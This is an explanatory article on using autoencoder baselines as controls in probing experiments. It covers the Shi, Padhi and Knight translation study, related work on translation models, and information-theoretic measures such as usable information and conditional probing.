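# Autoencoder baselines in tests of whether a neural network encodes a concept

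## What is an autoencoder baseline, and what claim does it test?

An autoencoder baseline is a control for experiments that test whether a neural network encodes a concept, such as the tense of a verb or the position of a ball in a picture. In the basic experiment, researchers train a small model, called a probe, to predict the concept from the network's internal activations, and score its predictions. For the control, they train the same kind of probe on the compressed vectors of an autoencoder, a second network trained only to compress and reconstruct its inputs. The second probe's score is the autoencoder baseline.

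Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, trace probing to neuroscience, where researchers in the early 2000s trained classifiers on brain recordings to identify what a person was looking at. In language research, Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, dates what may be the first probing studies to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings (vectors that stand for words).

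An image encoder is a network that turns an image, such as a frame of the video game *Pong*, into a vector of numbers. We can ask whether that vector encodes where the ball is. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (Anand, Racah and colleagues, 2019) presents a benchmark of such questions built from 22 Atari games, and the details below come from its set-up.

### Reading a ball's position from a network

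A *representation* is the vector of activations that a network produces for an input at a chosen layer. Each layer has its own representation, so a claim about encoding has to specify the layer. The encoders that Anand and colleagues compare turn a frame of 160 by 210 pixels into a vector h of 256 numbers. The *target variable* is the labelled quantity that stands for the concept, here the ball's horizontal coordinate, y. Its labels have to come from outside the network. These are easy to get for Atari games, because the game's program stores such coordinates in the console's 128 bytes of memory, and the researchers used commented copies of the games' code to work out which bytes hold which values.

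A *probe* is a small supervised model that learns to predict y from h while the encoder's weights stay frozen. If training the probe also updated the encoder, the encoder would learn to track the ball during the test, and the score would not show what the encoder had learned beforehand.

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds everything up:

ŷ = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₂₅₆h₂₅₆ + b

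where ŷ is the prediction and the probe learns the weights w and the offset b. If the target comes in classes, a linear probe computes one such sum per class and outputs the class with the largest. Anand and colleagues treat coordinates in this way, with 256 classes, one for each value that a byte can hold.

A nonlinear probe, usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), puts one or more hidden layers between h and ŷ. It can recover information that a linear probe misses. If the ball's coordinate equals the product of two activations that vary independently around zero, no weighted sum of the activations will recover it, but an MLP can learn to multiply them. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which presents a network that predicts how a scene will change, therefore reports both linear and MLP scores for the location and angle of objects. A poor linear score may mean that the representation lacks the information,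 or that it holds the information in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover. *Hyperspectral Variational Autoencoders for Joint Data Compression and Component Extraction* (2025) gives the second possibility as the reason to try an MLP next.

A probe with enough weights can memorise its training examples, so researchers score it on *held-out* data, which it did not train on. In the Atari benchmark, researchers train each probe on 35,000 frames, tune it on another 5,000 and score it on a further 10,000, with no frame in both the training and test sets. Video requires more care than this because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. *Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models* (2026) describes a stricter split for robot videos that keeps all frames of an episode in the same subset.

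For classes, the plainest score is held-out accuracy, the share of held-out frames for which the probe outputs the right class. For a quantity on a scale, the common score is R²:

R² = 1 − Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

The sums run over the held-out frames, and ȳ is the ball's average position. The numerator is the probe's squared error, and the denominator is the squared error of a rule that outputs the average for every frame. R² is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that is only as accurate as that rule, and it can be negative on held-out data. If the ball's position has a standard deviation of 20 pixels and the probe's root-mean-square error is 10 pixels, R² is 1 − 100/400, or 0.75.

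A target variable is *decodable* from a representation when a stated kind of probe can predict it on held-out data. The kind of probe must be stated because a probe of unlimited complexity could recover from the pixels whatever it recovers from the tenth layer. This holds in any network where each layer computes its output from the layer before, since no layer can then contain information about the ball that the earlier one lacked. Ivanova and colleagues report that neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina". A powerful enough decoder might identify objects from the retina's signals, but that would not mean that the retina recognises objects.

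"Linearly decodable" is a more informative description, because a weighted sum can do little computation of its own, but it is still weaker than it may sound. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, describe a standard practice of fitting a linear probe and calling the variable "represented" if R² is high. They distinguish linear decodability from a stronger property, in which the variable accounts for most of the variation in the representation. The ball's position could be linearly decodable and still account for very little of the variation in the 256 activations from frame to frame.

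### The autoencoder and its code

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to output a copy of its own input after squeezing it through a narrow middle. MIT's *Autoencoders* (2024), a chapter of course notes, sets out the parts, which work in this order:

1. The *encoder* E maps the input x, a list of d numbers, to a shorter list of k numbers, c = E(x). This list is the *code*.
2. The *decoder* D maps the code back to a list of d numbers, x̃ = D(c). This is the reconstruction.
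3. The *reconstruction loss* measures how far the copy is from the original. With squared error it is L(x, x̃) = Σⱼ (xⱼ − x̃ⱼ)², where j runs over the pixels.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of the encoder and decoder together, to make the total loss over all training images as small as possible.

The narrow middle forces the autoencoder to compress its input. If the code were as long as the input, the encoder and decoder could reach zero loss by passing every number through unchanged. A *Pong* frame has 33,600 pixels, so a code of 256 numbers has one number for about every 131 pixels. The encoder can compress a frame that much only by exploiting regularities, such as a background that hardly changes and a paddle that moves along a single line.

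Autoencoder training uses no labels. The code captures the ball's position only to the extent that this helps the decoder redraw the frame, and the procedure doesn't reserve any part of the code for it. According to MIT's notes, a code for handwritten digits might consist of the digit, its rotation and the thickness of the stroke, but training isn't guaranteed to find those quantities. For a probing experiment, the researcher sets the decoder aside after training and treats the code like any other frozen representation.

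For each input, the encoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE) outputs a mean and a standard deviation for every code unit, and the decoder reconstructs the input using a random sample from these distributions. Training adds a penalty to the reconstruction loss for distributions that differ from a fixed one, usually a standard normal.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the linear case. It finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on, and keeps only the first k coordinates. *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders* (Plaut, 2018) explains that PCA gives the smallest total squared reconstruction error of any linear method that compresses data to k numbers, and that an autoencoder with one hidden layer, no nonlinearity and a squared-error loss learns the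 same k-dimensional subspace.

The coordinates within that subspace differ, since PCA's are uncorrelated and ordered by variance while the linear autoencoder's are an arbitrary mixture of them. A linear probe can undo the mixing with its own weights, so it should score the same on either code, provided that its training doesn't penalize large weights. PCA also has an exact solution that needs no gradient descent, so a researcher can compute a linear autoencoder baseline without training an autoencoder.

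A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a common tool in interpretability research, differs from an autoencoder baseline because it is trained on a network's activations rather than the network's inputs.

### Three meanings of "the network encodes X"

Suppose a linear probe predicts the ball's coordinate from the *Pong* encoder with a held-out R² of 0.9. A researcher may then write that the network encodes the ball's position. That could mean at least three different things, some of them much stronger claims than others.

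**X can be read out.** This claim is only about decodability, and the probe's held-out score is direct evidence for it. Sometimes decodability is enough. Ivanova and colleagues give the example of predicting clinical disorders from brain data, where a working prediction is valuable however the brain carries the information. For an image encoder the claim is usually modest, since the ball was already in the input image and the encoder only had to preserve that information.

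**Training made X easier to read out.** Under this claim, the position was already in the pixels, perhaps in a form that only a complicated probe could extract, and the trained network converted it into a form that a weighted sum can extract. The claim is comparative, so an R² of 0.9 alone cannot establish it. It matters partly because of what Ivanova and colleagues call usability, meaning how easily later parts of the network could pick the information up. A linear probe stands in for such a later part, but they note that it does so imperfectly, because most layers compute nonlinear functions of their input and could extract more than a linear probe does.

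Probing alone does not show that **the network uses X**, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability methods by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). A network that plays *Pong* might hold the ball's position in its activations and still choose its moves on some other basis. Belinkov traces the problem to the probing procedure, in which the probe is trained after the network has learned its own task, and that task plays no part in the probe's score. Barez, Wu and colleagues add that a representation can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

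Researchers have to intervene to test the claim about use. In amnesic probing, for example, they take the direction w found by a linear probe, subtract each representation's component along w, and run the rest of the network on the altered vector. If the paddle now misses the ball more often, the removed information was contributing to play. Unchanged play would not prove that the position went unused, because the network may hold a second copy of it elsewhere.

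An autoencoder baseline tests whether training a network for its own objective made a concept, such as the ball's position, easier to read out than training for reconstruction does. It cannot overturn the claim that the concept is decodable, because a high probe score on the network's representation remains high whatever the autoencoder scores. It also does not test whether the network uses the concept, since neither probe measures the network's behaviour. Anand and colleagues include a VAE among the methods they compare, and they give every learned encoder the same architecture and the same 256-number output. The images, probe and representation size are therefore the same for the VAE and the other learned encoders, which differ in what they were trained to do.

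Other reference points give "easier" other meanings, and the choice among them can change the verdict. Four are common:

- *Majority class*: a rule that ignores the input and always outputs the most frequent label (or, for a quantity on a scale, the average).
- *Raw input*: the same probe, applied directly to the pixels.
- *Untrained encoder*: the same probe on the studied network's architecture with random weights.
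- *Supervised upper bound*: a network that trains from end to end on the labels themselves, as an estimate of the best attainable score.

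## Why compare with an autoencoder instead of with chance?

Chance is an easy baseline for a probe to beat. *Probing with Noise* (2022) explains that a probe can learn how common each class is even when a representation contains no information about the concept, and that training the probe on random vectors measures the score it can reach from class frequencies alone. A higher score means that the representation contains some information about the concept. But the concept is a property of the input, so almost any network that preserves much of its input will beat chance, whatever it was trained to do.

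*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) gives an example of how little beating chance can mean. A probe on the eleventh layer of a language model identified the correct emotion out of ten for 63.6% of held-out texts, where guessing gets 10%. A classifier that used only weighted word counts, with no neural network, got 54.6%. Word counts alone therefore achieved more than four-fifths of the probe's lead over chance.

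A better reference point than chance would contain roughly the same information as the studied network and differ only in its training. An autoencoder is a natural candidate because it is trained only to preserve its input. It also produces a fixed-length vector, which is convenient for sentences because a linear probe can't directly take a varying number of words.

### The premises

The argument for the control rests on five premises:

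- *Same inputs*: the autoencoder trains on the same inputs as the studied network. Otherwise a gap in scores could come from the data.
- *Same capacity*: the two encoders have the same architecture and produce vectors of the same size.
- *Same probe*: the probes have the same form, training examples and tuning.
- *Retention*: the code still contains the information that determines the concept, because the decoder needs it to rebuild the input.
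- *Neutrality*: reconstruction neither rewards the autoencoder for making the concept easy to read nor pushes it to make the concept harder to read.

If all five conditions hold, a higher score for the studied network means that its training objective made the concept easier to read out. Researchers can design the comparison so that inputs, capacity and probing are equal, but retention and neutrality are empirical claims about what autoencoders learn, and they may be false.

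Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, built artificial data for which an autoencoder does fail to retain the relevant information. Each observation has 102 numbers, of which two form a signal that changes predictably from one step to the next and 100 are fresh random noise. All 102 vary by about the same amount, so a reconstruction loss gives the signal no priority. Their variational autoencoder recovered the signal only when its code was nearly as long as the observation. With a shorter code, a probe would do badly because the autoencoder had discarded the signal, so the low score would not be evidence of how readable the code was.

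### Active or passive voice in a translator's sentence vector

In an early use of the control, Shi, Padhi and Knight asked whether a neural translator learns English grammar as a by-product of learning to translate (*Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, 2016). Some older translation systems had grammatical structure built in, but the neural ones were trained only on sentences paired with their translations, so any grammar in them had to come from that training.

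Their translators are encoder-decoder networks. The encoder, a recurrent network, reads an English sentence and updates its internal state after each word. The decoder then generates the French or German translation from the encoder's final state. Shi and colleagues left out attention, a mechanism that gives the decoder direct access to the states for individual words, because they wanted the final state to summarise the whole sentence.

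In the first experiment, they labelled 10,000 English sentences as active or passive and used the encoder of an English-French translator to convert each one into a vector of 1,000 numbers. They trained a linear probe (logistic regression) on 9,000 of the vectors and tested it on the other 1,000, where it got 92.8% right. Always guessing "active" would have got 82.8%. They then repeated the experiment with an English-English autoencoder, which is the same kind of network trained to reproduce the English sentence it is given. The probe on the autoencoder's vectors got 82.7% right.

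With 1,000 test sentences, some of these differences could be luck. The standard error of an accuracy p on n sentences is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error for the translator is √(0.928 × 0.072/1000), or about 0.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 91.2% to 94.4%. For the autoencoder it is 1.2 points, with an interval of roughly 80.4% to 85.0%. The gap between them is 10.1 points. If both probes were tested on the same 1,000 sentences, their errors may be correlated, but even in the worst case, where they never err on the same sentence, the standard error of the gap is only about 1.5 points. The gap is more than six times that, so chance in the choice of test sentences is not a plausible explanation for it.

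The tie between the autoencoder and the constant guess, at 827 correct answers against 828, is less informative because the interval includes true accuracies a couple of points above the guess. Accuracy can also miss information when one class is so common. For example, if a probe could use the code to raise its estimate that a sentence is passive from 17% to 40% for the right sentences, the code would contain information about voice, but the probe would still answer "active" every time.

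Sampling error also doesn't include random variation between training runs. *Probing with Noise* describes retraining each probe 50 times and averaging the scores, whereas Shi and colleagues report one score per encoder. A ten-point gap is unlikely to result from the probe's starting weights, but a second autoencoder, trained from different random weights, might have scored somewhat differently.

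### Two lower bounds and an upper bound

In their main experiments, Shi and colleagues compared the translators with reference models that they expected to do worse and one that they expected to do better. All of these models are two-layer networks with 1,000 units per layer.

Two autoencoders serve as lower bounds. One reproduces ordinary English sentences, and the other reproduces English sentences with their words scrambled. To copy a scrambled sentence, the network must retain the words and their positions, but it has no normal word order to exploit, so learning grammar would help it even less than it would help the first autoencoder.

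The upper bound is a neural parser trained to turn an English sentence into its parse tree, written as a string of brackets and labels. A parse tree divides a sentence into nested phrases, such as a noun phrase inside a verb phrase. Training therefore pushes the parser's encoder to make grammar accessible to its decoder. The parser is an imperfectly matched control because it trained on about 8.2 million sentences with parse trees (nearly all of them produced by an existing parser), while the translators and autoencoders trained on 4 million sentences each.

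Shi and colleagues then probed all five encoders for five grammatical labels. On voice and on tense (past or non-past), both autoencoders scored about the same as always guessing the most common label, while the translators and the parser reached about 95%. The three finer labels were the top-level structure of the sentence, the part of speech of each word, and the smallest phrase around each word. On these, even the autoencoders beat the constant guess, so they did encode some grammatical information, though the translators were still far ahead.

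The autoencoders were trained on the English side of the English-German data, so the premise that the autoencoder and the translator have the same inputs holds for the German translator but not for the French one. This probably matters little, since the two translators showed no large differences on the grammatical labels.

### Extracting whole parse trees

Voice and tense are single labels, so to test for deeper structure, Shi and colleagues froze each encoder, attached a new decoder with random starting weights, and trained it to output the sentence's parse tree. This decoder, which acts as the probe, is far more powerful than a logistic regression.

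The metric for the trees is labelled F1, which combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of true phrases that the prediction recovers. The scoring software accepts a tree only if it has as many leaves as the sentence has words, and many of the extracted trees did not. The table gives F1 on the accepted trees, and separately on the 569 sentences for which all five encoders produced an acceptable tree. The last column is tree edit distance, the average number of insertions, deletions and relabellings needed to turn the predicted tree into the true one.

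| Encoder's training task | Labelled F1 | Trees scored, of 2,416 | F1 on 569 shared sentences | Tree edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy scrambled English | 46.64 | 818 | 58.67 | 34.43 |
| Copy English | 59.35 | 796 | 70.91 | 31.25 |
| Translate to German | 80.34 | 974 | 85.36 | 17.11 |
| Translate to French | 79.27 | 1,093 | 86.62 | 17.77 |
| Parse English | 89.61 | 2,362 | 93.76 | 11.50 |

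The plain autoencoder scores 59.35, the translators about 80 and the parser 89.61. However, the autoencoder's score covers only a third of the test sentences and the translators' scores cover 40 to 45%, so these scores come from different sets of sentences. On the shared sentences, the translators' lead over the plain autoencoder shrinks from about 20 points to about 15. Those sentences are also short, averaging 12.5 words against 23.5 in the full test set. Tree edit distance is the safer measure here because it covers nearly every sentence. The translators also do better on this measure, with the plain autoencoder's trees needing almost twice as many corrections as theirs.

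The two bounds make the translators' scores easier to interpret. An F1 of 80 is hard to judge by itself, partly because it depends on how powerful the new decoder is. Shi and colleagues say they rely on comparisons with the reference models for this reason. On both sets of sentences, the translators score roughly two-thirds of the way from the plain autoencoder to the parser.

The upper bound also helps show what the translators lack. For most types of error, the translators' trees contain around twice as many mistakes as the parser's. The exception is an error in which the main word of a phrase gets the wrong part of speech, so the phrase is attached in the wrong place. This error is more than 16 times as common in the translators' trees.

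### Why not decode the sentence and then parse it?

The autoencoder reproduced its test sentences very well. It scored 89.11 on BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how closely the word sequences in an output match a reference text. The translators scored 24.59 for French and 12.60 for German, but their scores aren't comparable with the autoencoder's because a translation, unlike a copy, can be good without matching the reference.

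One objection is that anyone with the autoencoder's code for a sentence could run the autoencoder's own decoder, recover something close to the original sentence, and parse it with an ordinary parser. The parser that Shi and colleagues used to label their data has an F1 of 92.1 on correct English text. This two-step method might well extract better trees from the code than their new decoder did, and it would also recover voice and tense.

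Shi and colleagues raise the possibility themselves. They answer that they want to know whether the arrangement of the vectors reflects syntax, and that turning a vector back into words destroys that arrangement. The two-step method would instead test whether the grammar can be recovered by any means.

That is a reasonable answer, but it narrows what they can conclude. Their claim that the autoencoders "do not learn to record this information" goes beyond what the experiment supports. Their earlier wording, that voice is not *easily accessed* from the autoencoder's code, fits the evidence better. (Later work on "usable information" formally defined this distinction between information that is present and information that is easy to extract.) The distinction between the two methods is also less clear for parse trees than for voice. A sufficiently powerful tree decoder could learn to reconstruct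 the words internally and parse them, so the autoencoder's low F1 shows only that this decoder, as trained, did not learn to do so.

The objection assumes that a high BLEU score shows that the code retains the sentence, but it may not. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) probed sentence autoencoders with codes of 100 to 1,000 numbers. One of their tests was whether a probe could tell from the code if a given word was in the sentence. Accuracy peaked at 750 numbers and then fell, while BLEU kept rising. They hypothesize that a larger decoder predicts plausible English well enough to fill in words that the code no longer specifies.

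In the 2016 translation study, though, the scrambled-English autoencoder counts against that explanation. It scored 88.84 on BLEU, almost the same as the plain one. A decoder can't use normal word order to guess the next word of a scrambled sentence, so nearly all the information it used to reproduce the sentence must have come through the code. Adi and colleagues also found that a nonlinear probe could identify which of two words came first from their 1,000-number codes 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These autoencoders therefore seem to retain words and their order, and voice depends on little else.

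### How widely researchers have used the control

Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues soon found a similar result in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?* (2017). Information about Arabic word forms was easier to extract from an Arabic encoder that had learned to translate into English than from one that had learned to translate into German or Hebrew. The English translator also had the best BLEU score, so better output might go with better representations. To check, they trained an Arabic-Arabic autoencoder. It reproduced its test sentences extremely well, but its representations were worse than the translators' for predicting parts of speech and word forms. They concluded that good output goes with informative representations only when the network is translating and not "merely memorizing the data".

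Chang and Rafferty (2020), in *Encodings of Source Syntax*, compared five encoders, each trained to translate English into a different language, with one trained to copy English. They probed each encoder's state after every word for the phrases that contain the word. The baseline was the most common label for that word, so a probe could beat it only by using context. Probes consistently beat the baseline on all five translation encoders, but not on the copying encoder, which had a BLEU score of 99.9. Unlike the 2016 networks, these used attention, so the decoder could copy each word from the encoder's state at that word, and the encoder had little need to summarise the sentence. The result supports the general pattern, but it is a weaker test of what an autoencoder does when it has to compress.

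*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) comes closest to meeting the equal-inputs and equal-capacity premises. It kept the amount and type of training text and the encoder's basic architecture constant, and varied the task between translation, predicting the next word, predicting neighbouring sentences, and copying (the autoencoder). One probe predicted a detailed grammatical tag for each word. With 5 million training sentences and no attention, the probe reached 91.2% accuracy on the best layer of the translation encoder, 83.7% on the best layer of the autoencoder, and about 85% on an encoder with random weights. Training to copy therefore made the tags slightly harder to predict than no training did, at least for a probe with plenty of labelled examples. This is evidence against the premise that reconstruction is neutral, because part of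 a network's lead over an autoencoder may come from what reconstruction does to the autoencoder.

In vision, the variational autoencoder in Anand and colleagues' Atari benchmark was one competing method among several and not a dedicated control.

The autoencoder baseline never became a standard part of probing. Belinkov's 2021 review counts the 2016 translation study among the early examples of probing, but its discussion of comparisons does not mention autoencoders. It covers majority-class baselines, simpler word vectors, networks with random weights (which Conneau and colleagues used in 2018), upper bounds, and control tasks that a probe can solve only by memorising. *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* (2019) uses an upper bound similar to the 2016 study's, comparing translation encoders with encoders of the same architecture trained directly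 on the grammatical labels.

Two language-model studies from 2026 follow the same pattern. *From Encoding to Generation* uses word counts, the model's initial word vectors, a simple nearest-average classifier and shuffled labels. *What are They Thinking?* describes controls with randomised data and with smaller probes. These examples can't establish how often researchers use autoencoders as controls, but together with the review they suggest that language researchers do so only occasionally. One plausible reason is that a matched autoencoder requires a second full training run on the studied network's data, while shuffling labels or randomising weights requires none.

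## What does the gap between the two probe scores measure?

In the translation study by Shi and colleagues, a linear probe identified the voice of a sentence about ten percentage points more accurately from the translator's vector than from the autoencoder's code. In the information-theoretic sense, no vector computed from a sentence can contain more information about its voice than the code of an autoencoder that copies the sentence perfectly, so the gap doesn't necessarily show that the translator's vector contains more information about voice.

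### Processing cannot add information

The *entropy* of a target variable Y is the average uncertainty about its value, measured in bits: H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. For someone who knows the representation R, the remaining uncertainty is the conditional entropy H(Y|R), and the reduction is the *mutual information*:

I(Y; R) = H(Y) − H(Y|R)

This definition puts no limit on how much computation it takes to get from R to Y.

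Now let X be the input and f any computation on it, such as ten layers of a network. The *data-processing inequality* is

I(Y; f(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

This is the general form of the "decoding from the retina" problem, since anyone who has X can compute f(X).

An autoencoder is lossless if its decoder D recovers every input exactly from the code A. Decoding is also a computation, so the inequality applies twice:

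I(Y; X) ≥ I(Y; A) ≥ I(Y; D(A)) = I(Y; X)

The first and last terms are the same, so the middle terms must equal them. A lossless code therefore contains exactly as much information as the input, whatever the target variable is. The studied network's representation M contains at most as much as the input, which gives

I(Y; M) − I(Y; A) ≤ I(Y; X) − I(Y; A)

The right-hand side is the information about Y that the autoencoder lost. It is zero for a lossless code and can be large for a lossy one. The 2016 autoencoders seem to have retained the words and their order, so lost information probably explains little of the translator's lead in probe score on voice.

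Mutual information also does not depend on how a representation is arranged. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, give the example of a rule that maps every sentence to its own arbitrary integer. The integers have the same mutual information with any grammatical property as a neural representation that distinguishes every sentence, but almost no probe could use them to predict the property.

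### Does the inequality make probing pointless?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, turned the inequality into an argument against probing in general. They studied BERT, a language model that produces a vector for each word in a sentence, taking the other words into account. Their argument has three steps:

1. BERT never produces the same vector for two words in different contexts. The number of possible sentences is countable and the number of possible vectors isn't, so an exact coincidence has essentially zero probability.
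2. It is therefore possible in principle to recover the sentence from its vectors, as a lossless autoencoder's decoder does.
3. By the same chain of inequalities, the vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does.

If probing is meant to measure how much syntactic information BERT's vectors contain, we know the answer before running any experiment. Pimentel and colleagues call searching for syntax in this sense "nonsensical".

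Later work supports the first step, which was a plausibility argument. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that transformer language models map different inputs to different representations, and they found no collisions in billions of tests on six models. According to their proof, the property already holds when the weights are random, so it can't come from training.

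Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the best-performing probe, however complex it is, which contradicts the usual preference for simple probes. A probe's average loss can't be lower than H(Y|R), so subtracting that loss from H(Y) gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the best-performing probe gives the tightest bound. The researchers add that even a perfect probe would only reveal something about language. If it did better on BERT's vectors than on vectors for isolated words, the difference would measure how much a word's context matters to its grammar, and this would be the same for vectors from any lossless network.

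Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show how far real probes are from perfect ones. For eleven languages, they compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context, on predicting parts of speech. BERT's vector determines the word and hence its fastText vector, so it must have at least as much mutual information with the part of speech as the fastText vector does. They trained 50 multilayer probes for each estimate and kept the best. Even so, BERT's estimate was higher in only five languages. It was 0.27 bits higher in Korean and 0.13 bits lower in Turkish. They attribute the cases where BERT scored lower to the difficulty of learning the right functions from limited data. So the probes were measuring something other than mutual information, something that depended on how easily they could learn from each kind of vector.

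Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that BERT may make syntax easier to extract, and they recommend that future work define ease of extraction rigorously. Hewitt and colleagues conclude from the same inequality that probing should not estimate mutual information. An encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the decrypted text, because mutual information is defined without any limit on computation, even the computation needed to break the encryption. Decrypting the document is still useful, and they argue that a network's processing of a sentence can be useful in the same way.

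*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) revises the original argument, which both had co-written. They say the original argument considered only the limit of unlimited data, where there would be no reason to use a pretrained network. Their new measure is how much information a learner can extract after seeing a given number of labelled examples, and processing can increase that amount.

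The theorem shows that a network can't add information about a concept, but the network could still make the concept easier to read out, which is what an autoencoder baseline tests.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide the definition that the argument lacked. They start from a family V of permitted probes, such as all linear ones. Each probe f converts a representation into a probability for every possible value of Y. The remaining uncertainty is then the lowest average loss that the family can achieve:

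H_V(Y|R) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[R](Y)]

Here f[R](Y) is the probability that the probe gives to the true value, and "inf" (infimum) means the smallest loss that probes in V reach or get arbitrarily close to. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for probes that receive no representation and must make one constant prediction. *Usable information* is the difference:

I_V(R→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|R)

Xu and colleagues require that probes in V be able to ignore their input, which a linear probe does by setting its weights to zero, so usable information is never negative. Usable information equals mutual information if V contains every possible function. If V contains linear probes that predict a quantity Y with a fixed Gaussian error, usable information is R² multiplied by the variance of Y.

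The data-processing inequality doesn't hold for usable information. If a probe can read ordinary text but can't break the encryption, decrypting a message can raise the usable information from almost nothing to a large amount. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this is consistent with the original inequality, because the processing makes existing information more usable without creating any.

With A for the autoencoder's code and M for the network's representation, the network's advantage is

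I_V(M→Y) − I_V(A→Y) = H_V(Y|A) − H_V(Y|M)

H_V(Y) appears in both amounts of usable information, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. To estimate the difference, a researcher trains one probe on each representation and subtracts the network probe's held-out log loss from the autoencoder probe's. Hewitt and colleagues describe this as estimating how much more accessible Y is in one representation than in the other.

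A gap in accuracy can disagree with a gap in log loss. In the earlier example, the probe raises its estimate that a sentence is passive from 17% to 40% but still answers "active" every time. If it does this for three-tenths of the sentences and correctly lowers its estimate to about 7% for the rest, its log loss falls from about 0.66 bits to 0.55. The accuracy score misses this 0.11 bits of usable information.

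### An example with exclusive-or

Let a and b be independent random bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. Let Y be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The autoencoder's code is A = (a, b), a perfect copy of the input. The network's representation is M = (a, b, ab), which adds the product of the two bits. A and M each determine Y, so each has 1 bit of mutual information with Y.

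The probe family consists of logistic linear probes. On the code, such a probe computes z = w₁a + w₂b + c and predicts Y = 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Its loss depends on the margin m, which is z when Y is 1 and −z when Y is 0:

loss = log₂(1 + e^(−m))

The four equally likely inputs have these margins:

| a | b | Y | Margin m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −c |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ + c |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ + c |
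| 1 | 1 | 0 | −w₁ − w₂ − c |

The margins add up to zero whatever the weights are. Because the loss is convex in the margin, its average over the four inputs is at least the loss at a margin of zero, which is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. The probe can achieve this by setting all its weights to zero and predicting 50% every time. H_V(Y|A) is therefore 1 bit, the same as H_V(Y), so the code's usable information is zero.

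On M, the identity Y = a + b − 2ab allows the probe to use z = k(a + b − 2ab) − k/2 for some positive k, which gives every input a margin of k/2. The loss is about 0.18 bits with k = 4 and about 0.01 with k = 10. It approaches zero as k grows, so the usable information approaches 1 bit. The gap between the two representations is also 1 bit, although they contain the same information.

A slightly stronger probe, with one hidden layer of two units, closes the gap. The units are h₁ = max(0, a + b) and h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1). The second unit equals ab, so the probe itself computes the product that the network supplied, and h₁ − 2h₂ equals Y for all four inputs.

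| | Mutual information | Usable by a linear probe | Usable with two hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code (a, b) | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Network (a, b, ab) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Gap | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |

In this example, the best linear accuracy on the code is 75%, even though the code's usable information is zero. A linear rule reaches 75% by predicting 1 unless both bits are 0, which is right in three of the four cases. A probe trained on log loss instead predicts 50% in every case.

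### Conditional probing, and ties that hide a difference

Subtracting one probe score from the other can hide what each representation contributes. Suppose Y is the quarter of the *Pong* screen that contains the ball, with all four quarters equally likely, so that H(Y) is 2 bits. A linear probe can read from the autoencoder's code whether the ball is on the left or the right. The code represents top or bottom only as the exclusive-or of two random bits, which a linear probe cannot read. In the network's representation, a linear probe can read top or bottom, but left or right is encoded as an exclusive-or. Each probe obtains 1 bit, so the gap is zero even though the two representations make different bits of Y readable.

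Hewitt and colleagues designed *conditional probing* for such cases. They train one probe on the baseline and the representation joined end to end, and another on the baseline joined to a vector of zeros. The second probe's performance, subtracted from the first's, gives an estimate of

I_V(M→Y | A) = H_V(Y|A) − H_V(Y|A, M)

In the *Pong* example, a linear probe on both vectors can read the exact quarter, so the remaining uncertainty falls from 1 bit to zero and the conditional score is 1 bit. The half of Y that only the code makes readable doesn't lower this score.

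The two measures are related by simple algebra:

H_V(Y|A) − H_V(Y|M) = I_V(M→Y | A) − I_V(A→Y | M)

The ordinary gap is the amount the network adds to the code minus the amount the code adds to the network. In the *Pong* example, both amounts are 1, so the gap is 0. A tie therefore means that the two contributions are equal, and both may be large.

Hewitt and colleagues tested conditional probing on ELMo, a language model with two contextual layers above a context-free one. They used linear probes and took the context-free layer as the baseline. For coarse part-of-speech tags, ordinary subtraction gave the first contextual layer an advantage of 0.20 bits and the second 0.16, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. So about half of the apparent decline between layers came from information that was also readable in the baseline. In RoBERTa, a later model with twelve contextual layers,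 part-of-speech information also seemed to fade in the later layers under ordinary subtraction, but the part not available in the baseline persisted into much deeper layers.

In theory, the conditional score can't be lower than the ordinary gap, because a probe that receives both vectors can ignore the baseline. But for sentiment in ELMo's first contextual layer, the conditional estimate was 0.17 bits and the ordinary one was 0.18. Differences of a hundredth of a bit in these experiments may therefore be estimation error.

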